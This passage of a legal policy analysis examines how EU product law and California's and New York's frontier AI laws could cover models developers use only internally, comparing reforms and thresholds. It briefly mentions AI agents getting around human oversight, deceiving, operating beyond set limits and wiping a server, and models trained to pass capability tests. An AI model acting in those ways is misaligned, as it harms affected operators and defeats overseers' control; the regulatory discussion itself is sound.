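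Machinery law also has a narrow research exclusion, which covers machinery specially designed and constructed for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. If the AI Act's research exclusion had the same limits, a company could rely on it for a short study of an experimental agent on isolated computers, but not while the agent worked on the main code base every day.

Under the 2023 regulation, someone who modifies a machine after first use in a way its maker did not plan generally takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or raises a risk so that the machine needs significant new protective measures. The same applies to software changes. For machines designed to change their own behaviour, the maker's risk assessment must cover the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves.

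### What carries over to an AI model

Lawmakers could easily use the same drafting technique for AI by writing that a general-purpose model counts as put into service when its developer uses it for its own work. That would resolve most of the arguments about supply. The machinery rules also show that the EU can impose full product duties on a company that doesn't sell the product.

A press, however, stays in one factory and is finished before workers use it, so an inspector can visit it and compare it with the technical file. An AI model is harder to inspect this way because engineers can copy it to another data centre in hours and use it from any office with a connection. They can also use a snapshot of the model while training continues, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, so staff may be using a different snapshot by the time an inspector has read the file on the first.

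Predetermined change control plans are a partial solution. A manufacturer describes future changes in such a plan and gets them approved together with the device, so it doesn't need a new assessment for each one. The AI Act already allows this for high-risk systems, and the Commission has proposed it for medical devices. An AI company could similarly state in a plan that it will retrain its agent on its own code every week, but reassess the agent before giving it access to a new network. Freyer and colleagues caution that these plans cover only changes a developer can foresee, and that the proposal doesn't address agents or systems that keep learning without fixed limits. A plan could therefore deal with routine retraining better than with an unexpected jump in capability.

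The reason for lenient treatment is the part of the hospital exemption that applies least well to AI. Hospitals get lighter duties because they treat patients whose needs the market doesn't meet, and under the guidance, devices made purely for financial reasons don't qualify. A frontier company uses its own model mainly to gain a commercial advantage, so the hospitals' justification doesn't cover it. There may still be other grounds for lighter duties, for instance that internal use involves no customers who need instructions.

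### State laws that name internal use

California and New York name internal use in their laws, which avoids the problem of defining first supply. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Kwon and Casper, the two laws' provisions on internal use are nearly identical.

Under both laws, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its assessments when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use every quarter and note in its incident reports whether an incident involved internal use. The two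 laws differ mainly in enforcement:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register with the state | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | No |

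Neither law defines "extensively". A company could plausibly say that fifty engineers using a model for a month are still trying it out. Kwon and Casper note that the laws don't specify whether the test is how long staff use the model, how many tasks they give it or how far the company relies on the results. The dispute about first use under the AI Act would therefore become one about how much use is extensive.

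The quarterly reports also contain only a developer's summary, not its test data, and neither state has an independent way to check that summary. California lets a developer replace the quarterly timetable with another reasonable schedule of its own. The developer also sets the criteria for when changes to a model require new disclosures. New York can use its register to see which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally.

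The harm these duties address is also extreme. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that wiped a small hosting firm's server would fall far short of this. Even so, a developer covered by either law must have an internal process for assessing its unreleased models and report the results to an authority. EU law does not clearly require this for a model that stays internal.

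### Which internal models each reform would reach

EU institutions could extend the rules to internal models in four main ways. The table assumes that staff in the EU use the model and that the company has not released any version of it.

| Reform | Frontier model in daily use | Frontier model still in testing | Smaller general-purpose model in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer Commission guidelines | Probably, unless a court disagrees | No | Probably, but without the systemic-risk duties |
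| "Putting into service" extended to models | Yes | No | Yes, but without the systemic-risk duties |
| Lighter own-use regime | Yes, with fewer duties | No | Depends on where lawmakers set the limit |
| Trigger based on training compute or capability | Yes | Yes | Only if a capability test covers it |

### Clearer Commission guidelines

The Commission could act fastest by rewriting its guidelines, which need no vote in Parliament or the Council. It could state that, throughout the Act, deploying a system in-house counts as putting it into service, as its guidelines on prohibited practices already suggest. It could also explain when a trial becomes first use, and what makes an internal process essential to a product or service.

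These changes would help companies that want to comply but don't know when their duties begin. For the Dublin agent, the Commission would be explaining words already in the Act, so a court would probably agree with it. But the guidelines on the model inside the agent would still rest on Recital 97, a weakness that clearer wording cannot fix.

### Extending "putting into service" to models

Parliament and the Council could amend Article 2(1)(a) so that the Act also applied to providers that put general-purpose models into service. They would also have to change the definition of putting into service, because it covers only systems, along with the definition of a provider and the subject matter in Article 1(2). The research exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model would have to change too, because it might otherwise still exclude models that had never been placed on the market.

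The present definition also requires an intended purpose, which a model built for almost any task may not have. The Product Liability Directive's wording is better because it requires only the first use of a product in a commercial activity. Under that wording, the model would be covered once an engineer in Dublin used it for the company's work.

Lawmakers would then need to trim some of the duties, since those in Article 53 fit internal models poorly. They could apply only the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 to these models. That would also exempt a company or university that trains a modest model for its own staff.

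Only the Commission can formally propose such an amendment. Members of Parliament can ask for one, or try to add it when the Commission proposes other changes to the Act. Parliament and the Council could have added it in 2026, when they passed the Digital Omnibus, but they did not change these provisions.

The Commission also plans to revise the New Legislative Framework, as it announced in its single market strategy of May 2025. It planned a proposal for 2026, and the main aims include digital product documents and the circular economy. The revised framework could add own use to its standard definition of a manufacturer, as the machinery rules do. That would not change the AI Act, which has its own definitions. It could matter more for the Cyber Resilience Act, which follows the standard definitions closely, if lawmakers updated that Act to match.

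### A lighter regime for own use

Parliament and the Council could instead copy the structure of the medical rules. Under one provision, a model would count as put into service when its developer uses it internally. Another would replace most of the ordinary duties with a short list of conditions. The hospitals' conditions on quality management, documentation, reviewing experience from use and correcting problems would suit an AI company with little change, but the condition about equivalent products on the market would not, for the reasons above.

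A public declaration would be contentious because it would reveal that the model exists. A confidential one to the AI Office would serve much of the same purpose. The company would identify the model, describe its permissions and main uses, and list the safety measures it had left out. It would have to submit the declaration without being asked. If it only had to answer requests, as hospitals do under the EU regulation, the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe would remain.

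The regime would also need an upper limit, like the rule that bars hospitals from making their own devices on an industrial scale. A limit on the computing power a model uses in operation, or on what it may do without human approval, would fit better than a limit on the number of models, which would be pointless. The full duties would apply above the limit.

In medicine, the lighter regime relieves hospitals of duties that manufacturers clearly have. For internal AI models, there is no agreement on what duties companies already have. Companies that think they have none would see the same regime as a new burden, while those that accept the Commission's view of Recital 97 would see it as relief.

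### Triggers based on compute or capability

Lawmakers could also make a developer's duties begin when it starts a training run above a set size, or when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, rather than when the model is supplied or used. The Act already uses training compute for the early notification under Article 52, but only for a company that is, or will become, the provider of the model. California's law does not have that condition and covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

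Of these options, only a rule based on training compute covers a model that is dangerous before anyone relies on it, as the research model in the Hugging Face break-in may have been. Such a rule could have required an assessment and secure test conditions beforehand.

Parliament and the Council would have to make this change. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. But the Commission can't use that power to apply the duties to models that have not been placed on the market.

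Compute is easy to check and hard to disguise, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the result. A smaller model can acquire dangerous skills through better training methods or the tools engineers give it. A capability test is meant to measure that danger directly. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers such as sophisticated deception, operating autonomously beyond set limits, or advanced biological and chemical skills, but they warn that companies might train models to pass the tests. Pistillo notes that frontier developers have already included thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies. Companies can rewrite these thresholds, so a law would need its own.

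A rule could also depend on what the system does. Kwon and Casper propose asking whether the organisation relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The Dublin agent would meet at least the first two tests, whatever the company called its work. However, an authority would learn the answers mainly from the company. It seems best to combine the approaches, using training compute to decide which developers must report and these questions to decide how much they must do.

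### Research costs, relocation, secrecy and legal basis

Companies would object that new duties slow down research, and the medical rules give this objection some support. The Commission's evaluation of those rules, summarised in the proposal that the Council of the EU circulated, found high and often disproportionate compliance costs, and the Commission expects its changes to save more than €3 billion a year. But most of those costs come from the full procedure for devices on sale, not from the hospital regime. A threshold at the frontier would also spare most researchers, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay to assess the model. Delay would be a more serious problem if engineers had to wait for approval before each experiment. A duty to assess and report, without prior approval, would avoid most of that delay.

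Relocation is a stronger objection. If the rule depended on use in the EU, the company could escape it by blocking its Dublin engineers from using the agent. The Dublin office would lose a useful tool, and the agent would be no safer for anyone whose server it could reach from California. Freyer and colleagues report that some medical device manufacturers say they are considering leaving the EU market, but those that leave lose their European customers, while an AI company loses very little by keeping an internal tool out of Dublin.

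Lawmakers could discourage avoidance by tying the duty to the company's sales. Kwon and Casper mention restricting a developer's releases until it shows that its internal systems comply. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to sell any frontier model in the EU would have to report on its unreleased ones too. The rule would not reach a developer with no European customers, but the largest developers all sell in Europe. It would also be the most intrusive version of the rule, and the US government might well treat it as an EU attempt to regulate American research.

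Regulators in other industries already handle confidential information, so the objection about trade secrets concerns how companies should report rather than whether they should. An authority for AI would need secure facilities and staff who understand the models, and both are expensive. If the AI Office could not protect descriptions of unreleased models from spies, companies would have good reason to send as little as possible.

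The EU's legal power to act is the least certain point. The medical rules rest partly on Article 168(4)(c) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers public-health measures on medicines and medical devices but not AI generally. A rule on internal models would have to rely mainly on Article 114, the internal market power. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because the internal market power does not let the EU regulate the market generally. A law based on that power must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent obstacles that are likely to arise.

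If a company argued that a model nobody sells creates no obstacle to trade, the EU's best answer would be machinery law, which rests on the internal market power and has long covered machines built for own use. The EU could also point out that member states might write their own rules on internal AI, as California and New York have done, and that a company with offices in several countries would then face different duties for the same model. The EU's case is strongest for a model that staff use in the EU or that helps to produce something on sale there, and weakest for a rule triggered by training compute alone. Lawmakers who chose that trigger would be wise to tie it to the developer's business in the EU.
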